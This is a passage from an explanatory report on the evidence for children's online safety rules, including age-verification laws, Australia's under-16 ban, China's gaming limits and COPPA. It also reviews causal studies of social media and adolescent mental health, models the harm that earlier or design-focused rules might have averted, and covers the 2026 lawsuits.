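Browsing records solve some of these problems. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used a panel of about 550,000 American internet users who had installed tracking software on their devices. The software records a visit to Pornhub even if the person uses a VPN. The study compared devices in each state where Pornhub was blocked with devices in states where it was still available, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after.

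Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 largest pornography sites, about 50 were on sites that never complied with the laws. Another 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved from complying sites to non-complying ones, and 10 stopped. So about a fifth of the time spent on complying sites ended. The biggest gap in the laws was that sites could ignore them, which better age checks on Pornhub would not have fixed.

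The panel contained only adults, but the laws were meant to stop minors. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect signs of how teenagers behaved and found two that conflict. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But use fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without, and children may have accounted for some of that use. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, argued that the laws may restrict adults more than minors because minors are especially good at using VPNs. Only the evidence from young adults supports this argument.

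Changes in occasional visitors' behavior also barely affect total hours. Among devices that had visited any pornography site, the heaviest third averaged 36.8 minutes a week and the lightest third 0.13 minutes. If everyone in the lightest third had stopped, total time would have fallen by less than 0.4%. A ten-year-old who reaches Pornhub by accident or out of curiosity is probably more like that group, and is unlikely to install a VPN to get back. The laws could have protected many such children without visibly reducing total hours.

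The UK has no comparison group like the US states without a law, because its age checks began nationwide in July 2025. Researchers can only compare British visits to pornography sites before and after that date, and the figures may miss British visitors who start using a VPN.

### Australian teenagers and the tipping point

Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, studied Australia's under-16 ban by surveying 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 and a comparison sample of American teenagers in March and April 2026. About 27% of the 14- and 15-year-olds under the ban were complying with it, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago.

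Their explanation is that compliance has a tipping point, because a teenager loses less by leaving social media when friends leave too. Suppose every teenager would stay off if at least half of their friends did. A ban that removes 60% of teenagers would then last, but one that removes only a quarter would fail as those who left returned to join their friends.

Later results fit this account. Six months after the ban began, compliance had fallen to 6%, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*. This makes it less likely that the shift in children's beliefs about their friends was the start of a larger change, at least among 14- and 15-year-olds. But that age group was only part of a fairly small sample, and younger children with weaker habits may behave differently. Both surveys also took place after the ban had started, so a comparison with Americans can't show how much the two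 countries' teenagers already differed.

### Limits on playing time

China has gone further than Australia by limiting how long children may play. From November 2019, under-18s could play online games for 90 minutes on weekdays and three hours on weekends and holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and holidays, according to TechSpot.

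The largest study of China's playtime limits is *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023). The data came from Unity, whose software runs inside many games, and covered more than 7 billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion profiles between August 2019 and January 2020, according to PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working*. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. After the 2019 limits, an account was 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week (95% confidence interval 1.139 to 1.141). The researchers had decided in advance that anything less than a doubling was too small to matter, so they concluded that heavy play had not meaningfully changed.

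The interval is narrow because the dataset is enormous, but the data can't separate minors, whom the limits covered, from adults. There were more profiles than people in China, and most of the players were presumably adults. Suppose minors made up 15% of players and were as likely as adults to play heavily. If the limits had ended heavy play by minors altogether, the overall rate would have fallen by only 15%. That drop would also have been too small to count in a study looking for a doubling or a halving. The study also compared one period with another, and the later one ran up to the Lunar New Year holiday.

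*High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that most adolescents complied with the 2021 limit and that gaming time fell among both ordinary and heavy players. By contrast, when Zendle and colleagues checked the 2021 limit, they again found no meaningful change in heavy play. Both results can be right, because a large fall among teenagers might not show up in data mostly from adults. The study of adolescents is more relevant to whether the limits changed children's play, though teenagers have an obvious reason not to admit to breaking a government rule.

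South Korea's night-time shutdown law is better suited to a comparison. From 2011 to 2021 it barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. but left 16- and 17-year-olds free to play. Researchers can compare teenagers just below and above the age limit and ask about their sleep, which is more closely related to wellbeing than hours of play.

### Costs are easier to measure than benefits

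Researchers can download or buy records of uploads, game updates, searches and browsing time, but no public dataset shows when an advertising company stops building a profile of a seven-year-old. Johnson and colleagues did not try to estimate the value of the privacy that children gained from the YouTube settlement, and Kircher and Foerderer studied developers rather than players. The two studies therefore provide a lot of evidence about the rules' drawbacks and almost none about their benefits.

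Audits of children's apps measured some of the benefit of Google's advertising ban, so it can be roughly compared with the number of games lost. The share of apps that sent the phone's advertising ID fell from 59% in 2018 to 8.8% in 2023. If the same fall applied to all 121,136 children's games, about 60,000 of them stopped sending it. Kircher and Foerderer estimate that the ban led to the removal of 3,270 games from the store. The audits had no comparison group, and Google introduced other privacy policies in those years, so the ban may account for far fewer than 60,000. But it would need to account for only about a twentieth of them to match the number of games removed.

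This suggests that the published estimates, read alone, make the ban look worse than it was. Whether the ban was worthwhile is still unclear, because the missing new games are a bigger loss than the removed ones, and people disagree about how much it matters if an advertiser can recognise a child's phone.

Some of the measured losses may be benefits. The count of removed games includes those that Google took down for breaking its rules. Google removed three apps, with 20 million downloads between them, because they had collected children's personal data, and a study of app development records a removal like that as a loss. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that a fall in YouTube views is bad for children if they replaced educational videos with something worse, but may be good for them if they went outside instead. The drop in hand-written captions is probably the clearest loss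 to children in either study, because accurate captions can help them learn to read.

Not all the missing evidence favours regulation, though. Neither study followed what children did instead. In the browsing data on pornography, an hour on XVideos counts the same as an hour on Pornhub, but Pornhub had removed all its unverified videos after a newspaper article about child abuse material on the site. If its rivals were less careful, the ten hours in every 100 that moved to them may have done more harm than before. Johnson and colleagues also could not count children's channels that never started.

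The way companies label their data biases these studies against rules for children. YouTube marks which videos are for children, and Google's age ratings roughly identify which games are, so researchers can measure the effect on producers in something close to the right group. Few datasets identify which users are children, so studies of users mix children with adults. This shrinks any measured benefit to children towards zero, while the estimates of producers' costs shrink much less. The phone records in eSafety's evaluation should avoid this problem because they come from children, but those children all live in Australia, so the records will still lack a comparison group.

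## Causal studies of social media use and of single design features

A rule can prevent only the harm that its target causes. If Instagram makes a typical 14-year-old slightly unhappier, even a ban that every child obeyed would make that 14-year-old only slightly happier. The size of the harm therefore limits how large a benefit any evaluation of a rule could find.

Researchers usually report effect sizes in standard deviations because studies use different questionnaires. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move a child from the median past about eight of every 100 children, and an effect of 0.05 would move the child past about two.

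### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other American colleges in stages and opened to the public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates on which 775 colleges got access with 17 waves of a national survey of students' health. Their difference-in-differences estimate used colleges that did not yet have Facebook as the comparison group.

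Facebook's arrival at a college worsened an index of students' poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and is equivalent to the number of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 in every 100. The effect was largest among students whose traits, such as age and sex, made them most prone to mental illness, and it grew over the two and a half years of data. It was also larger for students who lived off campus, and Facebook changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. Braghieri and colleagues concluded that students were probably comparing their own social lives with what they saw of other people's.

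The study covers an early version of Facebook that no longer exists. As *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, that version had profiles and friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. The estimate may therefore be a poor guide to TikTok's effects. It also comes from college students, who are older than the children most of these rules cover. But if the estimate is right, some of the harm does not depend on feeds, and a design rule aimed at feeds would not prevent it.

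### Paying adults to stay away

The largest experiment on quitting social media took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all aged 18 or over, for *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Both groups had agreed to leave for a while and knew the study was about quitting, so it is less likely that one group reported feeling better just because it thought the researchers expected it to.

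The extra five weeks away improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The average psychological intervention improves people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for testing many outcomes. In an unplanned subgroup analysis, the team found that the Instagram effect came mainly from women aged 18 to 24, the participants closest to teenage girls.

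Phone records showed that people moved all of their Instagram time to other apps. The experiment therefore compared using Instagram with using other apps, rather than with time offline. A ban that covers only some apps may well shift people's time to the apps it leaves out.

Several of the co-authors worked at Meta, but the outside academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

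### Trials of cutting down

Smaller trials have reported larger benefits. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), which makes the case against the platforms, cites an analysis that pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants. The analysis found improvements of 0.19 standard deviations in depression, 0.28 in anxiety and 0.22 in wellbeing. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, also wrote *The Anxious Generation*, a book about phones and childhood.

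Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who doubts that social media does much harm, had earlier pooled 27 studies and found an average improvement of 0.088, which was not clearly different from zero. Haidt and Rausch reply that Ferguson mixed very short breaks with longer ones. When other researchers split the data, breaks of under a week made people feel worse (−0.175) and longer ones made them feel better (+0.156). This is plausible, because the first days without an app can feel like withdrawal. But dividing data after seeing the results can produce patterns that are due to chance.

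People in these trials also know whether they have given anything up, and they report their own moods, which may bias the results. Allcott and colleagues took more care to address this problem, used a far larger sample, and found effects between a fifth and a third as large as the pooled estimate for depression. The true average effect for adults is probably closer to theirs.

Four experiments at Carleton University in Canada, with more than 870 participants, found no benefit from asking young adults to limit their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day, according to Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* Most went over the limit. In the first three experiments, people who had been averaging nearly three hours a day cut back by only 12 to 29 minutes. The experiments are good evidence that telling people to use social media less doesn't help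 much, but they can't show what would happen if people actually used it less.

### Studies of adolescents

Most of these trials recruited adults, so the evidence on younger teenagers comes mainly from studies that follow them over time without changing their social media use. Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, used annual surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne. They compared mental health a year later between those who had used social media for more than two hours a day and those who had used it for less than one.

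Between the ages of 12 and 18, the heavier use was associated with 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 teenagers (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9) and 4.9 more cases of poor wellbeing. The risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. Among girls of those ages, the difference in high depressive symptoms was 10.8 cases per 100, though the confidence interval was wide (2.7 to 18.9).

If these differences are causal, the youngest children gain most from a minimum-age rule. But in the *BMJ* study, daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds did not fall under Australia's ban.

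The researchers adjusted for other differences between heavy and light users, but no adjustment is complete. For example, a girl who is lonely at school may spend more time on her phone and also become depressed later. Allcott and colleagues had experimental results for the same people, so they could check how well such methods work. They found that the usual correlational estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions. Another limitation is that the Melbourne children were 12 in about 2015, before TikTok launched outside China.

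Depression may also lead to heavier use. A five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents found that compulsive use and depressive symptoms reinforced each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, but it found no such cycle for anxiety (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*).

Imperial College London's *Children's extended social media use linked to increased depression and anxiety* reports that researchers who follow London schoolchildren suspect lost sleep explains much of this link. They do not think the evidence yet supports a social media ban for under-16s. If they are right about sleep, limiting night-time use could achieve a good part of the benefit of a ban.

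#### The Bradford trial

A trial in Bradford, in northern England, should provide much better evidence, but it has no results yet. The researchers aim to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 schools, according to the trial's entry in a public register (ISRCTN, *The IRL Trial*, 2026). For six weeks, an app will limit pupils in half of the year groups to one hour of social media a day and block it between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. Pupils in the other year groups will install the same app without the limits. The main outcome is anxiety, and the trial is due to finish in May 2027.

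Because the researchers assign whole year groups, a pupil's classmates face the same limit. The price is some loss of precision, since pupils in the same year group tend to be alike. If $N$ pupils are in groups of $m$, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in anxiety lies between groups, the trial is only as informative as one with this many unrelated pupils:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

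If $\rho$ is 0.01, which is a guess, 4,500 pupils in groups of about 135 provide as much statistical information as roughly 1,900 independently sampled pupils. The trial could then reliably detect an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations. It could confirm or rule out an effect the size of the 0.28 found for anxiety in the pooled trials, but could miss one as small as Allcott and colleagues found for Instagram.

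### The dispute over the evidence

Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge argue that social media is a major cause of the decline in young people's mental health since the early 2010s. Other researchers, including the psychologists Candice Odgers, Andrew Przybylski and Amy Orben, think the evidence is much weaker than Haidt and Twenge suggest.

In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book in *Nature*, Odgers (2024) wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". She argued that studies following people over time suggest that troubled teenagers turn to social media, not that social media causes their troubles. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support this, and that several newer ones find that heavier use comes before depression. The American study of 11,000 adolescents suggests that both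 happen, so reverse causation probably explains only part of the association.

The two camps also disagree about which average to use. A review of 226 studies found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch point out that this overall figure obscures the correlations the same review found with depression (0.13) and anxiety (0.18). This is a fair point, though a correlation of 0.13 means that social media use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression between people.

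Twenge and her co-authors analyzed a survey of more than 270,000 students aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries for the *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026). Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction was progressively lower among girls who used it longer. For boys, the pattern appeared only in Western Europe and English-speaking countries.

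Sceptics can find support in the same volume. Young people in Latin America use social media heavily and report high wellbeing. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those who feel they belong at school and those who don't is four times the gap between light and heavy users of social media. The Wellbeing Research Centre, which publishes the report, adds in *World Happiness Report 2026 complex global picture of social media and happiness* (2026) that young people who use social media for under an hour a day are happier than those who don't use it at all. None of these comparisons is causal, but they give some reason to doubt that every teenager would be best off without social media.

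Haidt and Rausch argue that even small effects matter across a population, and they are right about the arithmetic. On a common wellbeing scale, people average about 51 points with a standard deviation of 7, and a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7% of people score below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations would cut that share to 5.0%, a drop of about a third. With the effect of 0.041 standard deviations that Allcott and colleagues found for Instagram, it would fall only to 7.1%. Both calculations assume that everyone benefits equally and that the benefit lasts.

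Przybylski criticises how experts summarise the field. In another chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped. A government that relies on one such report may therefore be relying on its authors' choice of studies.

The sides are closer on policy than this suggests. Odgers also wrote that the platforms need considerable reform and that companies should design for users' ages, though she expected age limits to be ineffective or to backfire. Orben co-leads the Bradford trial. DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), a study for the UK's technology department, concluded that high-quality causal evidence was lacking.

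### Effects on a whole peer group

Haidt's best reply to the small effects found in trials is that a trial removes one person from a network that everyone else still uses. That person loses touch with friends, who are no more likely to meet in person than before. A trial of individuals can't measure what would happen if the whole group quit together, so it may understate the benefit of a ban that works.

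Haidt and Rausch cite a 2023 study led by Leonardo Bursztyn, the economist who later studied Australia's ban. American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked what they would want if most other students on campus gave it up too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would have paid for themselves and most of their peers to quit.

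Teenagers in a British pilot described the same problem. In May 2026, families with children aged 13 to 17 tried a 15-minute daily limit for each app, a night-time curfew or complete removal of the apps, according to Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026). Many teenagers felt isolated because their friends were still online. The pilot relied on interviews, and families' preferences influenced which restriction they got, so it can't show what the restrictions caused.

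Some British parents are trying to get around the problem by agreeing to delay smartphones until their children are 14. *Smartphones and children's mental health* (2026) describes their movement, Smartphone Free Childhood, which had spread to more than 165,000 parents by early 2026.

Group effects are not necessarily large, though. Braghieri and colleagues measured the effect on whole colleges, including any effect on students who never joined, and their estimate of 0.085 is only about one and a half to two times what Allcott and colleagues found for individuals. Today's apps may affect groups more strongly than early Facebook did, but nobody has measured this well. Four studies of the spread of fast broadband, in Germany, Italy, Spain and the US, also cover whole communities, and all found that young people's mental health got worse, particularly among girls and women. But broadband brought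 games, streaming and pornography along with social media, so the decline may not be due to social media alone.

Group effects can also count against a ban. The UK government's chief scientific adviser noted in *Beyond the headlines* that some children find support online that they would not have otherwise. A ban could take that support away, and a trial that leaves everyone else's accounts open would miss part of the loss. A ban that many children get around may produce neither the benefits nor the losses of a whole group leaving. The few children in eSafety's survey who gave up the restricted platforms after losing their accounts still had most of their friends online, much like people in an individual trial.

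### Experiments on single features

Studies of whole platforms can't show which part of the product does the harm, and a design rule has to name a part. The experiments on some of the best-known features tested adults:

- **Feed ranking.** In the same 2020 project as Allcott and colleagues, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users posts in order of date instead of ranked by an algorithm. These users spent less time on the apps. The outcomes were political, so the experiment says little about mental health.
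- **Notifications.** Fitz and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, delivered people's notifications in three batches a day. Their mood improved and their stress fell. People who got no notifications at all became more anxious.
- **Autoplay.** Schaffner and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use*, had some of 76 American users switch off autoplay, and they watched for less time.

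The notification result is a reason to doubt that more restriction is always better. Teenagers may also respond differently from adults, because more of their notifications come from friends they will see the next morning.

#### Prompts and delays for teenagers

Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, did test design features on minors. They recorded the phone activity of 269 Danes aged 13 to 17 for six weeks. After two weeks, they randomly assigned each teenager to one of three interruptions that appeared when they opened a social media app: a prompt to reflect, a request to plan how long to stay, or a short wait.

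Waiting cut daily use by 38% and planning by 34%, compared with the first two weeks. The prompt to reflect had no significant effect. The teenagers tried to open the apps less often and gave up more often when interrupted, but stayed longer once they got in. This is a large change in use for such a small change in design, and the comparison with the reflection group makes it unlikely that timing alone explains the drop.

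The teenagers' wellbeing did not fall, but the experiment had only about 90 teenagers in each group and could easily have missed a gain or loss of 0.2 standard deviations.

The failure of the reflection prompt suggests that health warnings, which four American states require on social media, may not work either. ScholarPeer's *Social Media Warnings Outdo Platforms' Own Screen-Time Nudges* (2026) describes a Stanford trial in which 1,012 teenagers and young adults rated such warnings as more discouraging than the platforms' own screen-time reminders. The trial measured what participants thought of the messages, and the Danish results suggest that a message can make sense to teenagers without changing what they do.

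#### Defaults and optional tools

Default protections almost certainly reach more children than optional tools, but no published trial appears to have compared the same protection as a default and as an option. The main evidence for defaults is therefore that few families switch tools on. Suppose a delay cuts use by 38% for every child who has it. If it is on by default and 70 of every 100 children leave it on, average use falls by 27%. If it is optional and 10 of every 100 choose it, which is more than the share of teenagers on Instagram with parental supervision, average use falls by less than 4%.

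The real gap could be smaller, because the Danish teenagers had agreed to take part, and children who get a delay without asking for it may be quicker to turn it off or find a way round it. In the British pilot, families found the automatic curfew the easiest restriction to enforce and were the most likely to want to keep it. But the curfew left daytime use largely unchanged, and some teenagers used their phones more before 9 p.m.

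There also seems to be no published trial of private accounts by default or of blocks on messages from strangers, for minors or adults. The platforms could run one fairly easily, since they routinely test changes on random groups of users, but they have little reason to publish an unwelcome result. In 2020 Meta tested a week without Facebook, and participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to Haidt and Rausch, Meta then stopped the work, and the results came out five years later through a lawsuit.

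### Harms that the averages leave out

Nearly all these studies measure mood or symptoms across a whole group, so they can miss severe harm to a few children. The clearest example is sextortion, in which an offender gets a sexual image of a victim, often by posing as someone the same age, and threatens to share it unless the victim sends money or more images. Haidt and Rausch quote a Snap employee who wrote in 2022 that the company received about 10,000 sextortion reports a month, a figure not limited to children, and that this was probably a small fraction of the total.

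Unwanted sexual contact is much more common. When Arturo Béjar worked at Instagram, he surveyed its users in many countries, and 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch extrapolate this to 5.7 million American adolescents a week. That is too high, because 13% of the 39 million they start from is 5.1 million, and because they apply a rate for Instagram users aged 13 to 15 to everyone aged 10 to 19 on any platform. But if half of the roughly 13 million Americans aged 13 to 15 use Instagram, the same rate still implies more than 800,000 a week.

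Severe harm to a small share of children barely changes the average. Suppose one child in 200 is a victim of sextortion in a year, and that child's wellbeing falls by one standard deviation. Average wellbeing across all children would fall by 0.005 standard deviations, about an eighth of the Instagram effect that Allcott and colleagues found. A trial would need more than 600,000 children in each group to detect that reliably.

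The lack of trials also matters less here. When an offender threatens a 14-year-old, the cause of the child's distress is clear without a control group. It is still unclear how many of these offenders a private account or a block on strangers' messages would stop, and how many would reach the child through another app. Researchers could find out by using a survey like Béjar's to count unwanted approaches before and after a change in the default settings, without measuring average mood.

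## Would earlier or design-focused rules have reduced harm?

Nobody can study a rule that never existed, but researchers have measured several of the things that would have decided how well it worked. The harm that a rule averts is roughly

$$H = N \times s \times c \times k \times e,$$

where $N$ is the number of children exposed to a product and $s$ is the share of them the rule covers. Compliance, $c$, is the share of covered children whose services do what the rule requires. Of those children, $k$ is the share not lost to circumvention or displacement, and $e$ is the average benefit to each child who remains. Because the factors multiply, one very small factor can ruin a rule.

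The table applies this to 1,000 children under 16 who use social media. Benefits are in standard deviations of wellbeing, so a total benefit of 1 could mean that ten children each gain 0.1. A proxy is a measured figure for something similar.

| | Consent rule | Minimum-age rule | Design rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share covered | 0.03 (assumed) | 0.61 (measured) | 0.6 (assumed) |
| Compliance | 0.43 (proxy) | 0.25 (measured) | 0.36 (proxy) |
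| Share not lost | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.23 (measured) | 0.7 (assumed) |
| Children reached | 6 | 35 | 151 |
| Benefit per child | 0.02 (assumed) | 0.1 (assumed) | 0.03 (assumed) |
| **Harm averted** | **0.1** | **3.5** | **4.5** |

The consent column is based on the assumptions that 30% of the children are under 13, that services know this about one in ten of them, and that one parent in five refuses consent. Its compliance figure is the share of children's apps in which the 2018 audit found no potential violation. The measured figures for the minimum-age rule come from eSafety's first results in Australia. For the design rule, compliance is the share of Instagram's teen safety features that testers found at least partly effective. The benefit of leaving social media, 0.1, is a guess between the results of the large Facebook and Instagram experiment and those of smaller trials.

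The consent rule fails because it covers too few children. Perfect compliance would raise its total only to 0.3, while covering all 1,000 children would raise it to about 4. For the minimum-age rule, compliance and circumvention matter about equally. Fixing either one would raise the total to 14 or 15, and fixing both would raise it to 61.

The design rule's estimated total depends most on the benefit per child, which nobody has measured for a whole set of default protections. Plausible values range from 0.01 to 0.1 and give totals from 1.5 to 15. The design rule comes out slightly ahead in the table because it helps many children a little. The minimum-age rule does better if the benefit per child is below about 0.023, which is less than a quarter of the assumed gain from leaving social media.

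The consent column also leaves out children who stayed off Facebook altogether because of its minimum age of 13, a by-product of COPPA. Nobody knows how many there were, but if the age limit kept away 50 in every 1,000, at 0.1 each, that would be worth 5, roughly 40 times as much as the consent procedure.

The model also treats the factors as independent, but the children who try hardest to get round a rule may be the ones at greatest risk. It leaves out the downsides of a rule too, such as the loss of online friends.

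### If the FTC had enforced COPPA from 2000

In 1998, Congress heard about risks to children's safety as well as data collection. Bedoya (2023), then an FTC commissioner, reviewed the record in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*. In 1997 the FTC had examined KidsCom, a pen-pal website that gave children's contact details to other users without telling parents. An FTC official cited FBI testimony that releasing such information could give predators access to children. Senator Richard Bryan, who sponsored COPPA, told colleagues that some sites asked children when they were alone after school.

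Bryan also worried that companies would build a relationship with a child without the parents' knowledge. At the Senate hearing, Kathryn Montgomery of the Center for Media Education described a Batman website that asked children to be good citizens of Gotham by filling in a "census". She warned that marketers could already track a child's emotional responses to different messages and use them to build "psychographic profiles". Her warning, given eight years before Facebook introduced News Feed, describes the data behind a modern feed fairly well.

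But Congress had little help in working out where this might lead. Berg notes in *COPPA as Catalyst* that the Republican majority that took office in 1995 had sought to close the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress impartial technical advice.

If the FTC had made every service comply from 2000, children on social media would still have benefited very little, by the model's estimate, because services could avoid knowing who was under 13. Privacy would have improved much more, since the apps that shared children's locations were breaking a rule that already covered them.

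Earlier enforcement could also have reduced children's contact with strangers. In 2018, the FTC brought a case against a website for new actors that allegedly asked more than 100,000 under-13s for details such as their body measurements and let adults message them. In its 2019 case against Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, the FTC alleged that adults could find users within 50 miles and message them. A better-staffed regulator might have found both services earlier.

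But COPPA's remedy for such a product is parental consent, which doesn't make a messaging system safer. In 2022, the FTC brought COPPA claims against Epic Games, but it also alleged that Fortnite's default settings let adults talk to children by live voice chat and that Epic had made the setting to turn it off hard to find. So the FTC could challenge a dangerous default without a new design law, but it did so only after children had reported threats and sexual harassment.

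### If COPPA had covered teenagers

The bill Bryan introduced in July 1998 defined a child as anyone under 16. Sites would have needed a parent's consent to collect data from children 12 and under. For older children, sites would have had to make reasonable efforts to tell parents about the data collection and let them stop it.

Civil liberties groups objected that notices to parents could deter teenagers from looking up sensitive subjects. The final Act left teenagers out. Edward Markey, who worked on the law in the House of Representatives, has since said that 13 was too young but the best he could get.

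Lawmakers seem to have chosen the age line with data collection in mind. In its 1998 report, the FTC stressed that children lack the judgment to deal with requests for personal information. A 14-year-old probably understands a web form better than a nine-year-old does, but may still be unable to stop scrolling at midnight or recognise a sextortion attempt. Lawmakers in 1998 could not have foreseen Instagram, but they knew that teenagers used chat rooms and that adults approached them there.

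On paper, extending COPPA to children aged 13 to 15 would have improved its worst factor, the share of children covered. If 70% of the 1,000 children are in that age group and 63% of those have given their true age, the share covered would rise from 0.03 to 0.47, and the harm averted from 0.1 to about 2. This generously assumes that notifying parents works as well as asking for their consent.

The companies' response could have wiped out that gain. If Facebook had barred under-16s as it barred under-13s, without checking birth dates, millions of teenagers would probably have claimed to be older and so missed the protections that Instagram introduced for teenagers in 2021. An extended COPPA could have left 14-year-olds worse off unless it also required companies to check ages, which was hard to do cheaply in 2000.

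Better enforcement of the existing age limit might have helped the plaintiffs in this autumn's Los Angeles trial more than a higher limit would have. S.J., 16, and K.D.B., 18, say they began using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at around nine, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). If that is right, they were using most of these platforms about four years before they reached the existing limit.

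### If a design code had existed by 2012

By 2010 legislators could see what kind of product children were using. Facebook had hundreds of millions of users, iPhones could show push notifications, and research soon confirmed that large numbers of under-13s were on Facebook. A code could have required private accounts, limits on messages from strangers and quiet hours at night, all of which were technically possible.

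In 2009 the European Commission persuaded Facebook, MySpace and other companies to sign the Safer Social Networking Principles, a voluntary code that included private profiles for under-18s by default. When the Commission had 14 sites tested in 2011, only Bebo and MySpace limited minors' profiles to approved contacts by default. This is the closest thing to a trial of an early design code. Regulators knew which default they wanted but had no power to impose it, which suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle.

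A binding code would probably have done better. After years of mostly offering optional tools, several large companies changed their defaults in 2021, when the Children's Code became enforceable. A British child who turned 13 in 2012 was 22 by then and had gone through adolescence without those defaults.

A 2012 code limited to problems that lawmakers could observe and prove would have dealt mainly with privacy and contact with strangers, and much less with feed recommendations. TikTok had not launched, and Instagram didn't rank posts by algorithm until 2016. Lawmakers also lacked good evidence that social media affected teenagers' mental health. The study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges, for example, came out in 2022.

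Children could not easily have supplied the missing evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in research published by the Nuffield Foundation, brought together 49 young people aged 14 to 24 to discuss growing up with technology. They said they had often not recognised harm when it happened and had accepted distressing content as part of everyday life. The institute concluded that reactive regulation had allowed significant harm. Their accounts support the finding about recognising harm much better than the conclusion about regulation, because none of them had grown up under an earlier code.

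### What the companies knew

Companies had better information than legislators, at least in later years. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and US authorities. The documents included a 2019 presentation in which company researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that girls who struggled with loneliness, anxiety or sadness were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Both claims rely on what teenagers believed had caused their feelings, which is much weaker evidence than an experiment. The documents are better evidence that Facebook knew of a possible problem and did not tell the public.

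Facebook's research doesn't show that lawmakers could have acted in 2012, because the company did it years later. But a legal duty to assess risks to children might have made the company do the research sooner, and a regulator could have asked for the results. A company may do less research, though, if it has to share what it finds.

At the states' trial against Meta in Oakland, California, in August 2026, Arturo Béjar testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record on child safety and privacy.

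### The 2026 trials

In March a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of similar lawsuits. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It set damages at $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

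The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. YouTube also argues that it is a video service rather than social media. The companies' main legal defences are Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment's protection of speech. Kaley's lawyers avoided Section 230 by focusing on features such as autoplay rather than particular videos.

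Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the Section 230 argument on 9 June and refused to order a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes a Meta spokesperson who expects an appeals court to overturn the ruling. Both companies filed appeals in July.

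The verdict doesn't settle the scientific dispute. A jury decides whether a company's conduct probably contributed to one person's injuries, while the experiments estimate an average across thousands of people. The jury could be right about Kaley even if Instagram's average effect is close to zero. Later cases don't add much evidence either. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies. Meta settled with S.J. and K.D.B. in October, which left Snap as the only defendant in their trial.

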